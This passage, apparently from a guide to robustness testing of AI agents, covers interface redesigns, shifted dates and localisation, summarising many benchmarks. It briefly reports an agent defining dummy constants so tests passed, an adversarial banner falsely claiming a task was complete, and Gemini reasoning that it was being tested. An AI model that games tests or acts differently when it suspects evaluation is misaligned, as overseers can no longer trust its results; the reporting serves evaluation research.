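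The third is the number of runs. Drăgoi had about 250 runs per agent for each version, and Mahmud's team had 520 or 560 per configuration. With run-to-run variation this large, Drăgoi's study could have missed a loss of a few points. His agent runs cost about $1,200, and the runs and testing together took over 570 hours of computing time, so he doubts that repetition alone is a practical way to measure such small effects.

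Both studies kept the new names meaningful. Drăgoi's tool requested names that a programmer might have chosen, and Mahmud's used synonyms, so neither study shows how a coding agent performs when names are uninformative. Drăgoi suggests that names chosen to confuse the agent might have a greater effect.

A project's version history also preserves old names. When Mahmud's team added too many unused methods, the agents often noticed and restored the project to its earlier state, so the team limited how many it added. An agent that restores a renamed project brings back the old names, and its repair may then fail tests that use the new ones. The tester should therefore remove the history or start it from the renamed project.

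## Changing the order, position and look of interface elements

Some agents work through an application's screen, clicking, typing and scrolling as a person would. For these agents, a tester can swap two orders in a list, move the refund button, zoom the page or switch to a dark theme. The tester can make these changes without altering the shop's records, so the correct final state stays the same, although the agent may need to click in a different place.

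Software companies often make such changes. *SKILL.nb* (2026) compares three versions of GitLab, a website for storing and sharing code. In version 15.7, the user sees a project's past changes by clicking a link labelled with the number of changes. Versions 16.11 and 18.9 have a History button instead, and its position in the toolbar differs between the two.

### What the agent receives

An interface agent receives a screenshot, a list of the page's elements, or both. A program builds the list from the page's code and gives each button, link and text field an index, usually with its type and text. An agent with the list can reply "click 12", while an agent with only a screenshot replies with pixel coordinates. *WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026) tested both kinds of agent on mock websites. Five families of agents received only screenshots, and the others received an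 indexed list or the page's text, usually with a screenshot.

Suppose the shop's page lists Lee's two orders, each with a refund button 100 pixels wide. The button for the headphones is element 12, centred 100 pixels from the left edge and 280 from the top. The button for the keyboard is element 14, centred at (100, 400). The table gives the correct click for refunding the headphones after each change.

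| Change to the page | Correct click by index | Correct click by coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | (100, 280) |
| The two orders swap places | 14 | (100, 400) |
| The style sheet moves the buttons to the right | 12 | (900, 280) |
| The page shrinks to 70%, towards its top left corner | 12 | (70, 196) |
| Dark theme | 12 | (100, 280) |

An agent that repeated its old click would sometimes refund the wrong order. After the swap, element 12 and the point (100, 280) both belong to the keyboard. After the zoom, the keyboard's button is centred at (70, 280) and spans 35 to 105 pixels horizontally, so a click at (100, 280) lands on it. In both cases, Lee receives 45.00 euros for a keyboard that is past its return date.

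All four changes give invariance relations, because the correct result is still one refund of 80.00 euros against A-1042. A tester who compared the agent's clicks would first have to map them from one version of the interface to the other. In benchmarks that score only a single click, the click is the outcome, so moving the target gives a relabelling relation.

In this example, an agent that uses only the list wouldn't notice a change in the theme, the zoom or the button's side of the page. Real lists are less stable. If the developer also moves the button in the page's code, its index can change, and a list of only the visible elements grows when zooming out reveals more of the page. The list can also differ from what's on the screen, and *RealGUINoise* (2026) finds that having a list doesn't by itself make an agent robust.

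### When position or colour carries meaning

If the instruction is "Open the first result", reversing the results changes which one is correct. The tester can treat this as an output-changing relation and work out the new first result, or leave the task out of the reordering test. Order can also carry information that the instruction doesn't mention. If a search page shows relevance only by the order of its products, shuffling them removes information the agent may need.

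The word "last" is harder to handle because it can refer to time or to position on the screen. *OpenApps* (Ullrich, Su and colleagues, 2025), a set of simulated apps for testing agents, includes the request "Send Charlie my last message from Bob". The correct message is the most recent one. If the tester redesigns the messenger to put new messages at the top, the correct message stays the same, but an agent that picks the bottom one will now send the wrong message.

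Colour needs the same care. If red text is the only sign that an invoice is overdue, a black-and-white theme hides the answer.

A redesign can also require a different skill. In one version of the mock railway site that Emelyanov and colleagues built, the agent picks a date by clicking a day in a pop-up calendar. In another, it has to type the date in the numeric format that a text field expects. The request and the correct date are the same in both versions, but an agent may fail at one and not the other.

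WebPageBench has 87 follow-up tasks of this sort, made from 25 source tasks, and 82 of them change only one control or the colour theme. The sites log an event, such as "city selected", with its details whenever the agent completes a step. Every version of a control logs the same event, so the success rules can stay the same. A check that read the answer from the page would have to change with each design.

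### Themes, fonts and content in OpenApps

Ullrich and colleagues built six apps: a calendar, a messenger, a to-do list, a map, a shop and a code editor. They gave seven agents fifteen simple tasks, such as adding "Buy milk" to the to-do list, and ran more than 10,000 trials. Each app had a default version and seven variants. Three variants changed the look (dark, black and white, or a hard-to-read script font). Four changed the content (German text, long descriptions, misleading descriptions, or adversarial text such as a banner stating that the task is complete). No variant moved or reordered the elements.

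A run succeeds only if the complete state of the apps, including every calendar event and message, matches a target state. Ullrich and colleagues chose this golden-state comparison over checking only for the requested change or rewarding agents for copying a person's steps.

The best-known result is for Kimi-VL, whose average success ranged from 63% on the best interface version to 4% on the worst, excluding tasks it never solved in any version. Over all tasks, the range was 29% to 2%, with the lowest scores on the German and adversarial versions. Changes in appearance alone lowered its success from 29% to 12%.

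Ullrich and colleagues report that Claude 4 Sonnet's scores on sending a message ranged from 75% to 20%. In their detailed results for forwarding a message, it scored 100% with long descriptions, 20% with the dark theme and 22% with the default version. The dark theme therefore made almost no difference, and most of the other changes helped.

Such a range also exaggerates the effect of the changes, because each figure comes from only a few runs (22.22%, for example, fits two successes in nine). If an agent succeeded half the time in every version and made five attempts at each, the gap between the best and worst of eight versions would still average about 61 percentage points. Averages over all the tasks are more reliable, and they show much smaller effects on the stronger models.

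| Agent | Default | Black and white | Script font | Dark theme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78% | 82% | 84% | 81% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 75% | 77% | 76% | 69% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 41% | 42% | 43% | 5% |
| Kimi-VL | 21% | 29% | 23% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 8% | 5% | 3% | 5% |

Changing the content also had little effect on the two strongest models. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 75% to 82% across the content versions, and GPT-4o scored 78% to 82%. UI-TARS fell from 41% to 19% with long descriptions, while Qwen2.5-VL rose from 8% to 23% with misleading ones.

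UI-TARS was the only agent in the table that worked from screenshots alone. In the dark theme it opened an app irrelevant to the task in 50% of runs, compared with 5% in the default theme. Ullrich and colleagues suggest that the dark theme's lower contrast caused this. Contrast can't be the whole explanation, because in a separate experiment on screen resolution, UI-TARS succeeded in 6% of dark-theme runs at 1920 × 1080 pixels and 61% at 1280 × 720, with the same colours.

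The kind of observation affected GPT-4o's success more than any change in the interface's look. When it received the element list with the screenshot, it added items to the to-do list correctly in all ten combinations of popular fonts, colours and languages. With only the screenshot, it failed in all ten, so its success drop was zero in both cases.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence of how the strongest agents of late 2026 would perform. Emelyanov and colleagues have tested newer models, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, but their published scores combine source and follow-up tasks, so the effect of each design change isn't known. Two other studies from 2026 measure the effect of interface changes more directly, but mostly on small open models.

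### Zoom, shuffled buttons and remembered positions

In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) gave models one screenshot of a web page and an instruction such as "Click on 'Submit' button", and the model had to return a point inside the right element. Testing single clicks shows whether a model can find the target, separately from the other ways an agent can fail over a long task. The three models, Qwen2.5-VL, UI-TARS-1.5 and GTA1, each have 7 billion parameters and share the same base, but their developers trained them further in different ways.

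The test used 390 steps from saved copies of real websites. For each step, Wang and colleagues made three altered pages: one at 70% zoom, one with smaller text, and one with shuffled buttons and a new visual style. Their program then located the target on each altered page and updated the correct answer to match. Some instructions described the target by its surroundings, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". The program rewrote these for each page, since shuffling can put something else above "Email". The researchers reviewed every step by hand and kept only those with the right target and instruction in all four versions.

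Each model answered both kinds of instruction, with and without writing out its reasoning first. This gives 12 comparisons of 390 pairs each, or 4,680 pairs per change.

| Change | Correct before, wrong after | Wrong before, correct after | Net loss | Significant comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 5.2 points | 9 of 12 |
| Shuffled buttons, new style | 378 | 320 | 1.2 points | 1 of 12 |
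| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 0.7 points | 0 of 12 |

Zooming out did the most harm, lowering the models' scores by 3 to 8 points depending on the model and the kind of instruction. Shuffling and restyling changed nearly as many answers, about 15%, but almost as many became right as became wrong. One significant result in 12 could easily be luck at the usual 5% threshold, and some of the changed answers may be ordinary variation between runs.

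On some zoomed pages, the models clicked whatever now occupied the place where the target had been at full size. In the earlier example, the same mistake leads the agent to refund Lee's keyboard. The models answered from the zoomed screenshot alone, so they weren't repeating an earlier click. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models had learned in training where such elements usually appear, and relied on that position instead of working out what the element was for.

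The models' trouble finding targets by their surroundings fits this explanation, since a model that understood the layout should be able to find targets either by name or by a neighbouring element. On unaltered pages, the models found 87% to 93% of targets when the instruction named them, but only 35% to 66% when it described them by a neighbour. UI-TARS had the largest drop, from 91% to 35%.

The result for shuffled buttons fits the remembered-position explanation less well, because shuffling also moves targets but caused little net loss. Zooming out also shrinks targets, which could explain part of the loss it causes. At 70% zoom, a button has about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so a slightly inaccurate click is more likely to miss. A tester could separate the two explanations by moving a target without resizing it, then resizing it without moving it. If the model relies on remembered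 positions, many of its misses in the first test should land where the target used to be.

### The same app on different people's phones

Two people who open the same app see different posts, songs and conversations, in a different order. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) tested whether agents could carry out the same request for different users. They filled simulated versions of ten phone apps, including Spotify, Reddit and WeChat, with content chosen to suit each of ten invented users, and shuffled the lists. The apps worked identically for everyone. Each user had 120 tasks, for a total of 1,200.

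Six agents that received screenshots but no element list succeeded on about half the tasks, but each succeeded for all ten users on only 16.7% to 25.8% of the 120 tasks. The agents ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness in their answers, so most of this inconsistency probably came from the differences between phones and targets.

The average success rate for a user ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%. For targets that all ten users shared, with the same instruction, the gap between the best and worst user was 6.9 points. This is weak evidence that some users' phones are harder than others, because each user's average covers 360 runs, and chance alone would produce a gap of about 8 points if every run were an independent coin toss. The gap was larger, 13.6 points, for targets from the users' own content, but those targets differed from user to user.

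Park and colleagues also divided each task into smaller goals, such as opening the list of liked videos and then choosing the right one. The agents' success rate on these goals was about 12 points lower on screens with user-specific content than on screens that were the same for everyone. Personalisation may explain only part of the gap, because the shared screens mostly involve common navigation buttons, while the user-specific ones often require finding one item in a list of 20.

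Agents often chose a competing item instead of the target, especially when they had to scroll to reach the target. In one run, the agent opened a post with a similar title instead of scrolling further. In another, the correct video was already on the screen, but the agent opened a different one from the same list. Both instructions gave the target's exact title. Remembered positions can't easily explain these errors, since a plausible item near the top can mislead an agent that has never seen the list.

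Park and colleagues changed the content of the lists as well as the order, so we can't tell from their results how much the order matters. A tester could measure that by shuffling the same 20 items. If the agent succeeds when the target comes first but not when it comes fifteenth, it probably stops looking too early.

The team found a smaller gap in recordings of 83 people using their own phones. The same six models' average success rate was 4.9 points lower on parts of tasks where the screen had user-specific text (the paper's introduction gives 6.4). This comparison is across different tasks in different apps, so other differences could account for the gap.

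### Training on more than one layout

If agents fail because they learned one layout too well, training on varied layouts might help. Wang and colleagues tried this with UI-TARS, training it on restyled, zoomed and small-text pages with a method that adjusts only 0.042% of the model's parameters. None of the training mixtures improved its average accuracy. With about 25,000 examples instead of 6,500 it got worse, and on zoomed pages with named targets its accuracy fell from 85.3% before training to 77.2%. Training on 25,000 real examples from other datasets also made it worse. Training that adjusts more of the parameters could still work.

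Ishmam and Marino (2026), in *TimeWarp*, had better results with websites that imitate designs from different eras of the internet. They built six versions each of an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with the same 231 goals in every version. Screenshot-based agents were vulnerable to the changes. Text-based agents coped better, but training them on a single version made them brittle, much as training on one set of action names did to the AgentLM models.

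To get training data for every version, Ishmam and Marino had a person refine a written plan on one version and a stronger agent follow it on each of the others. A plan such as "search for the article, then read its second section" still works after a redesign, whereas a recorded click does not. Training on this data raised the success rate of Qwen-3 4B from 20.4% to 37.7%, and that of Llama-3.1 8B from 0.7% to 27.0%. Varied layouts may account for only part of the gain, because the smaller models also learned to copy the stronger agent's reasoning and plans. The versions also differed in workflow as well as layout, and some modern ones had pop-up advertisements.

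Park and colleagues rewarded consistency across users directly. They first trained Qwen3-VL-8B on successful examples, which raised its success rate from 47.5% to 55.1% but slightly reduced the share of tasks that succeeded for every user. They then ran the model on the same task for two users, twice each, and rewarded the runs that got further on the user-specific screens. Success on ten new users rose to 64.5%, and the share of tasks that succeeded for all of them rose from 20.0% to 27.5%. Training on eight users instead of one added 8.6 points to the success rate after five rounds.

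The researchers call this result exploratory because they picked the training tasks by looking at which ones earlier models solved for some test users but not others. The model never trained on the test users' phones, but the gain might be smaller on tasks chosen without this information.

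## Shifting the current date and stored timestamps

Lee's refund depends on how long ago the shop delivered each order. An agent has to find the current date and the delivery dates, then subtract each delivery date from the current date. A tester can shift the current date and all the stored dates by the same amount, which preserves these intervals, or shift only the current date, which changes them.

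### Moving every date, or only the clock

Write t for the current date and d for a delivery date. A uniform shift adds the same number of days, k, to both, and the interval doesn't change:

(t + k) − (d + k) = t − d.

A clock-only shift adds k to the current date t and leaves the stored timestamp d unchanged, so the interval between them changes from t − d to (t − d) + k. The table applies both shifts to the refund task, which has a 30-day limit.

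| Change | Clock | Headphones | Keyboard | Correct refund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 December 2026 | 24 days | 45 days | 80.00 euros |
| Every date forward 364 days | 3 December 2027 | 24 days | 45 days | 80.00 euros |
| Only the clock forward 10 days | 14 December 2026 | 34 days | 55 days | None |
| Only the clock back 15 days | 19 November 2026 | 9 days | 30 days | 80.00 and 45.00 euros |

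The uniform shift is a relabelling relation whose map h adds 364 days to every date in the acceptable final states, including the timestamp on the new refund. In the last two rows an order crosses the 30-day limit, so those clock-only shifts are output-changing relations. The clock can't be set much further back, because before 10 November the database would list a delivery that hadn't happened yet.

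A uniform shift has to change every date the agent might read, including those in confirmation emails, invoices and file properties. If the tester forgets to shift the deliveries table, the headphones will seem to have been delivered 388 days ago. Relative phrases such as "delivered yesterday" usually stay correct, but the tester has to rewrite dates such as "delivered on 10 November".

The two relations expose different faults. The agent that always refunds the first order passes every uniform shift but fails when only the clock moves forward ten days. A uniform shift instead exposes agents that depend on particular dates, such as one whose developer wrote "today is 4 December 2026" into its instructions.

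### Where a uniform shift breaks

A uniform shift preserves intervals in days, but a task can depend on other properties of a date:

- If the shop pays refunds only from Monday to Friday, a shift of 365 days moves the clock from a Friday to a Saturday.
- Months end on different days. If Lee asked for a refund on everything delivered in November, a 364-day shift would move an order from 1 November 2026 to 31 October 2027 and out of the request.
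- Adding a calendar year to each date is not a uniform shift when a leap day intervenes. From 4 February to 6 March is 30 days in 2027 but 31 in 2028, one day too late for a refund.
- Public holidays stay put. A 364-day shift moves Christmas Day 2026 to 24 December 2027.
- Most of Europe puts its clocks back on 25 October in 2026 and on 31 October in 2027. From noon on 27 October 2026 to noon 30 days later is 720 hours. After a 364-day shift, the same interval starts in summer time and lasts 721 hours, which matters if the shop counts hours.
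- A browser rejects a website whose security certificate has expired, so the agent may be unable to open the shop at all.
- A coding task may install newer versions of the packages it uses.
- The model may know facts about the real date, such as when a product went on sale.

The length of the shift determines which calendar problems arise. The third column of this table applies to tasks whose dates all fall in 2026.

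| Shift | 4 December 2026 (a Friday) becomes | Day and month | Weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| 364 days | Friday 3 December 2027 | One day earlier | Same |
| 365 days | Saturday 4 December 2027 | Same | Changes |
| 4,018 days (11 years) | Friday 4 December 2037 | Same | Same |
| 10,227 days (28 years) | Friday 4 December 2054 | Same | Same |

Shifting dates by any multiple of seven days keeps the weekdays. A shift of 28 years does this and also keeps the pattern of leap years. It spans 10,227 days (28 × 365 + 7 leap days), which is a multiple of seven. This holds between 1901 and 2099, since neither 1900 nor 2100 is a leap year. Holidays with fixed dates keep their weekdays, but the date of Easter can change. It falls on 5 April in 2026 and 29 March in 2054.

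The problems with certificates, packages and the model's knowledge remain whatever the length of the shift, and long shifts make them worse. Some older software can't represent dates after 19 January 2038, which rules out shifting forward 28 years to 2054. Shifting back 28 years instead puts Lee's refund in December 1998, a month before the euro existed. For most tasks, it is safer to shift by 364 days and check for month ends and holidays.

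### Controlling the clock

An agent can learn the date from its instructions, a clock tool, the operating system, an email or a label on a web page, and all of these have to agree. *SentinelBench* (2026), a benchmark of agents that monitor websites over long periods, explains that this is hard in a browser because browsers use the time to verify certificates, pace page updates and display labels such as "posted 5 minutes ago". Speeding up simulated time would therefore require every component to follow the same clock.

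A benchmark can avoid part of the problem by leaving the current time out of its requests. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026), a revision of an earlier web benchmark, changed a search for locksmiths "open now" to a search for locksmiths open at 10 a.m. The answer no longer depends on when the agent runs, although it can still change if a shop changes its hours. However, the reworded task can no longer test whether the agent checks the time.

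Another approach is to freeze the environment. *ChurnBench* (2026), which studies agents that work from stored copies of company data, fixes two timestamps per run, one for when the copy was made and one for when the agent gets its question. Changing only the second timestamp would be a clock-only shift if the underlying data stayed the same. Freezing the data during a run makes it exactly reproducible but somewhat less realistic, because real records keep changing.

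In *TimeMachine-bench*, Fujii, Morishita and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Python projects as they would have been on two different dates. Python's installer, pip, normally gets packages from PyPI, a public index. The researchers put a program called pypi-timemachine between pip and PyPI to hide every release after a chosen cut-off date, so pip installs what it would have installed on that day. This controls which releases pip can install, but not the clock that a running program reads.

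The older date was the date of the project's saved code, and the newer one was 31 July 2025. Among projects whose tests passed in the older environment, 36.8% failed at least one test in the newer one, although their code had not changed. One project from April 2023 broke because pandas, a package for working with tables, had moved from version 1.3.5 to 2.3.1, which lacked a function the project called. A tester who moves the clock on a coding task should therefore keep the package versions fixed, or the follow-up task may need repairs that the source task didn't.

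The task in TimeMachine-bench is to make those repairs. Fujii and colleagues checked 100 of the broken projects by hand and gave them to agents built on 11 models. Success ranged from 52% for Llama-3.3 to 99% for Claude Sonnet 4. The agents could run the projects' tests up to ten times, and the score counts only whether the tests pass. In one project, Claude Sonnet 4 couldn't find where a package had moved some constants, so it defined dummy ones, and the tests passed. The scores also don't measure a drop in success, because the older environment had nothing to repair.

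### Different dates, same questions

Most of the evidence on shifted dates comes from question answering, where a model receives a date and a question and returns text. There is less evidence from agents. Some of the agents searched the web to answer questions, and others consulted a clock before giving advice. Of the studies below, only TimeMachine-bench checked what an agent had changed in its environment.

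Many models receive the current date in their system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message. In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested whether this date affects answers unrelated to time. They ran nine models with every date in 2024, keeping everything else fixed. The table shows the gap between a model's best and worst dates.

| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
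|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three datasets) | 2.52 points | 6.06 points |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7.75 points | 14.42 points |
| Writing Python functions (HumanEval) | 4.81 points | 7.32 points |

The researchers attribute the larger gaps in mathematics to longer answers, in which a small early difference can change the reasoning that follows. Asking Llama 3.1 8B to reason step by step on multiple-choice questions also increased its sensitivity to the date.

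These gaps are between the best and worst dates in a year, so they overstate the effect of a typical date change. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, had a gap of 2.11 points, but the standard deviation across dates was about half a point. Changing the wording of the system prompt varied accuracy by the same amount, so the effect isn't specific to dates. No date was consistently good or bad, and a date that raised one model's score was as likely as not to lower another's.

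Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six models on four benchmarks, under settings that reproduced every answer exactly when the date stayed the same. Between two dates from 2024 to 2026, a median of 6.6% of answers switched between correct and incorrect, but accuracy changed by a median of only 2.3 points because most of the switches cancelled out. Moving the date by a single day switched 4.3% of answers, and changing only the batch size switched 4.2%.

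Switches like these are another reason to use the success drop instead of counting changed results. Even so, a drop of two or three points after a uniform shift would be weak evidence that an agent handles dates badly. Running several shifts, such as 7, 14 and 364 days, would show how much the result varies from date to date. The unshifted runs also need a fixed date. Zahran and colleagues found that none of the 11 widely used evaluation tools they examined fixed the date by default.

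### Dates a model disputes

Zahran and colleagues also searched for the dates that did the most harm, allowing any year from 0000 to 9999. Two Llama models lost up to 36.5 points, and the other four models had no statistically significant loss. Many of the lost answers were refusals in which the model questioned the date. In one, the model wrote that its knowledge ended in December 2023 while "the current year is 3846". Llama's template places that cut-off directly above the current date, which may contribute to these refusals, though other models' templates also state a cut-off.

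The large drops in score came from particular dates that the search had found, not from extreme years in general. With the day fixed at 14 July, no year from 0001 to 9999 lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score by more than 5.2 points on the two benchmarks where it had lost the most. A tester who picks one distant date is therefore unlikely to pick a harmful one, though it remains possible.

Models have also disputed correct dates. In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Google's Gemini 3 offline before its release. According to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*, the model's training data ran only through 2024, and it accused him of trickery until it got access to live information. Storyboard18's *Google's Gemini 3 fell into 'temporal shock'* (2025) reports that other users described similar exchanges.

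Access to search results didn't always resolve doubts about the current date. The blog post *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* quotes reasoning from February 2026 in which Gemini 3.0 Pro described real 2026 news as satire or simulation, and treated the date in its prompt, 12 February 2026, as a further sign that it was being tested. The model's final answers were nearly always reasonable. Another post, *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, quotes reasoning in which the model treated a nonfiction article about 2025 as a "purely fictional scenario".

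The posts describe individual cases and don't measure how often the problem occurs, but they suggest that uniform shifts into the future may cause it. An agent might treat Lee's refund as hypothetical because the clock reads 2027, and the tester could mistake this for an error in applying the return policy. If the agent succeeds after a shift into the past but fails after an equal shift into the future, the cause is more likely the date's distance from its training data than the date arithmetic.

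### Search agents and the current date

The answers to questions about "this month" or "the past 3 days" depend on when the questions are asked. *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows* (Zhou, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduces RT-QA, a benchmark of about 320 such questions in Chinese. Each question comes with a program that extracts the current answer from an official website. The researchers tested eight models as agents that could search the web and open pages, and included the exact time in their instructions. Over six days in January 2026, average accuracy ranged from 30.7% for Qwen3-235B to 46.5% for Doubao-Seed-1.8.

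Zhou and colleagues analysed more than 7,000 failed runs and attributed 20% of the failures to errors with time and 45% to poor searching. In one run, the agent had to identify a city from an event in October 2025 and then find exhibitions starting "this month" at the city's museum. It correctly identified Shenzhen but then searched for exhibitions in October 2025, although the date was 14 January 2026. The researchers call this temporal confusion. In the refund task, an agent would make the same mistake if it calculated the return period from the date of Lee's last email.

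Agents often answered questions with one such intermediate step less accurately than questions with two or more. Claude-4.5, for example, correctly answered 39.2% of the first kind and 46.9% of the second. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the harder questions made the agents plan more carefully and avoid confusing the dates. To test this, they added a "time anchor", an instruction to prioritize the current time over any date found during the search.

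| Questions | 10 January | 15 January | 20 January, with time anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| One intermediate step | 33.0% | 40.2% | 40.4% |
| Two or more | 39.0% | 44.1% | 37.3% |

The researchers conclude that the results confirm their explanation, but the table gives little support for it. With the anchor, accuracy on the one-step questions was almost the same as it had been without it five days earlier. The order reversed because accuracy on the harder questions fell, from 26 to 22 correct answers out of 59. There was also no run without the anchor on 20 January, and results vary a lot by day in this benchmark. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, went from 30.1% to 41.6% overnight.

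A separate experiment varied only the instructions given to Qwen3-235B. Its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 24.6% when the instructions stressed real-time information, and to 28.2% when they also required the agent to convert phrases such as "yesterday" into dates. Adding an instruction aimed at temporal confusion, which told the agent to distinguish past dates from the current one, raised accuracy by only another 2.4 points, to 30.6%.

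RT-QA does not isolate the effect of changing the date, because the websites change too. A difference in results between two days can come from the clock, the news or the search engine.

### Agents with a moved clock

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) changed only the current date. In their example, a user books a medical check-up for 6 May and gets advice on fasting beforehand. On 5 June the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening. An agent that recommends fasting has missed that the appointment date has passed. But an agent also can't assume that the user attended, because there is no record of it.

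Su and colleagues wrote conversations about events such as visa interviews and thesis defences, and set a virtual clock to dates before and after each event. The conversation, the stored notes and, in the basic version, the user's question stayed the same. The agents could call a tool to read the clock, and across five models and 940 responses they reliably did so when the question gave no date. Many then told the user to prepare for an event that had passed, sometimes after noting in their reasoning that the date was over.

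Putting the current date in the context reduced the error. Stating that the event's date had passed eliminated it, so the agents had trouble applying the date, not finding it. Agents that stopped treating the event as upcoming often made the opposite mistake of assuming that it had taken place as planned. The agents only gave advice, which left no final state to check, so a language model judged their answers. In the refund task, the corresponding failure would be an agent that reads the date as 14 December, works out that the headphones were delivered 34 days earlier, and refunds them anyway.

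Elapsed time also affects whether an agent should look something up again. A stock price needs a new lookup after a few minutes, whereas a published regulation usually doesn't. In *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind*, Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2025) took 1,864 conversations in which an agent had already used a tool, and gave each a short, medium or long gap before the user's last question. People judged whether the agent should call the tool again, and the researchers kept the 3,016 cases with clear agreement. No model exceeded 65% balanced accuracy against these judgements, even with timestamps on every message; guessing would give 50%. The models chose only the next step, and the standard was human preference rather than a calculated result.

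Training can teach a model to use elapsed time, at least in a narrow setting. In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose actions such as refreshing stored data that had expired. The model received the elapsed time as a separate numerical input and was 93% accurate. Accuracy fell to 33% when the times were shuffled between examples, which shows that the model was using them. Training with the time written in the prompt gave higher accuracy, 98.9%. The model picked from a fixed set of options and did not act in an environment.

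*EverydayBench* (2026), a benchmark of 77 tasks on live websites, reran agents on later dates and their ranking stayed the same, but as with RT-QA, the websites had also changed. No published study appears to have rerun an agent benchmark with its clock and all its stored dates shifted together. Thinkingbox would be a good place to start because it already fixes the time of each task. The tester would add 364 days to the clock, the records and the golden states, exclude tasks that depend on holidays or month ends, and measure the drop in success.

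## Changing language, units and data formats

If Lee's shop opens in another country, its pages may show the same order with different dates, prices and button labels. Some of these changes only rewrite a value. For example, "80.00" in English notation becomes "80,00" in German. Others convert the value, so 80.00 euros becomes a different number of dollars. The table gives an example of each change and the final state a tester should expect.

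| Change | Example | Rewritten or converted | Correct final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date order | 10/11/2026 to 11/10/2026 | Rewritten | Same refund |
| Decimal mark | 80.00 to 80,00 | Rewritten | Same refund |
| Currency | 80.00 euros to 86.70 dollars | Converted, with rounding | Refund of 86.70 dollars |
| Weight | 2 kg to 4.41 lb | Converted, with rounding | Any weight the agent records is in pounds |
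| Time zone | 15:00 in Berlin to 14:00 in London | Converted exactly | Refund recorded at the same instant |
| Interface language | "Refund" to "Erstatten" | Rewritten | Same refund; notes may be in either language |
| Tool reply | JSON to a table | Rewritten | Same refund |

The table assumes that the shop stores dates and amounts as values and formats them only for display. If the shop stores them as text, the map h has to rewrite them too.

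### Dates and decimal marks

The shop delivered the headphones on 10 November 2026, which is 10/11/2026 with the day first. An agent that reads the month first gets 11 October, counts 54 days instead of 24, and refuses the refund. The keyboard's date, 20/10/2026, shows that the shop puts the day first, because 20 cannot be a month. If Lee had bought only the headphones, the agent might have no way to tell which order the shop uses.

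The date 03/04/2026 has the same problem, since it means 3 April in Britain and 4 March in the United States. Each year has 132 such dates, because every month has 11 days whose number could also be a different month. If both readings fit everything the agent can see, a failure shows a flaw in the test rather than in the agent. The tester can keep the ambiguous date and state the date order in the shop's settings, which makes the test fair but not trivial.

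A decimal mark is ambiguous when exactly three digits follow it. In English, "1,234" is more than a thousand and "1.234" is slightly more than one, while in German the meanings are reversed. "1.234,50", however, has only one sensible reading. A price such as "80,00" is clear to a person, but a program that deletes commas turns it into 8000. The refund tool's description should therefore specify which format it accepts.

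Kaye (2026), in *Analysis of Numerical Localisation in LLM Translations*, measured how well five small models rewrite dates, times and numbers when translating between English and German. Each model received 700 sentences and could earn two points on each, one for the right value and one for the right format. The best model, Qwen3-4B, scored 92.2% on numbers translated into German but only 64.1% on dates translated into English. The five models averaged 50.3%, or 53.3% when the prompt stated each language's formatting rules. Some errors changed the value, such as "14 Uhr" (2:00 pm) becoming 2:30 pm.

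Kaye's scoring accepted both British and American date orders, so it could have missed a swapped day and month. It also rejected correct dates if a model spelled them out in words. The models were translating text, not acting in an environment. No published agent test appears to change only the date order or only the decimal mark and then check the final state.

### Currency, rounding and tolerance

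If the shop's prices stay in euros but its policy now requires refunds in dollars at 1 euro = 1.0837 dollars, the agent has to convert the price and round it to the nearest cent.

| Refund | Euros | Exact dollars | Rounded dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headphones | 80.00 | 86.696 | 86.70 |
| Keyboard | 45.00 | 48.7665 | 48.77 |
| Sum of the rounded refunds | | | 135.47 |
| Both orders converted together | 125.00 | 135.4625 | 135.46 |

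If Lee can return both orders, an agent that converts each refund separately refunds one cent more than an agent that converts the total. With ten orders, the difference can reach five cents. The policy should specify when to round, or the state check should accept both totals.

The exchange rate also has to be stated. An agent that remembers a rate of 1.08 would refund 86.40 dollars. That is reasonable if the shop gives no rate, but wrong if the policy specifies 1.0837. With a stated rate, a tolerance of one cent is enough for a single refund. A tolerance of 10% would accept anything from 78.03 to 95.37 dollars, including the 80.00 dollars an agent would refund if it changed the currency without converting the price.

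The tester must also choose a rule for rounding values exactly halfway between two whole units. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026) adapted τ-bench for Japan, converting prices at 150 yen to the dollar and rounding to the nearest yen. At that rate a cent is worth 1.5 yen, so every price with an odd number of cents falls halfway between two whole yen. For example, 10.99 dollars is 1,648.5 yen. The rule taught in most schools rounds this up to 1,649, but Python's built-in function rounds halves to the nearest even number, which here is 1,648. If the database uses one rule and the state check uses the other, the check would mark a correct refund of this amount as wrong.

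Rounding can also change which outcome is correct. Suppose an agent has to book the nearer of two hotels, 3.2 and 3.4 km away. If the tester converts the distances to whole miles, both hotels are listed as 2 miles away and the task no longer has a single correct answer. The tester should keep enough digits to preserve every comparison the task depends on, including comparisons with limits in a policy.

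### Units that don't fit the country

Bui, Park and colleagues (2025), in *On Generalization across Measurement Systems*, asked seven open models for facts in different units. The questions covered income per person in 148 countries, food prices by weight, and distances between cities. The models answered from memory, and scores fell as percentage error rose. An estimate 24% off scored 76, and one off by 100% or more scored 0.

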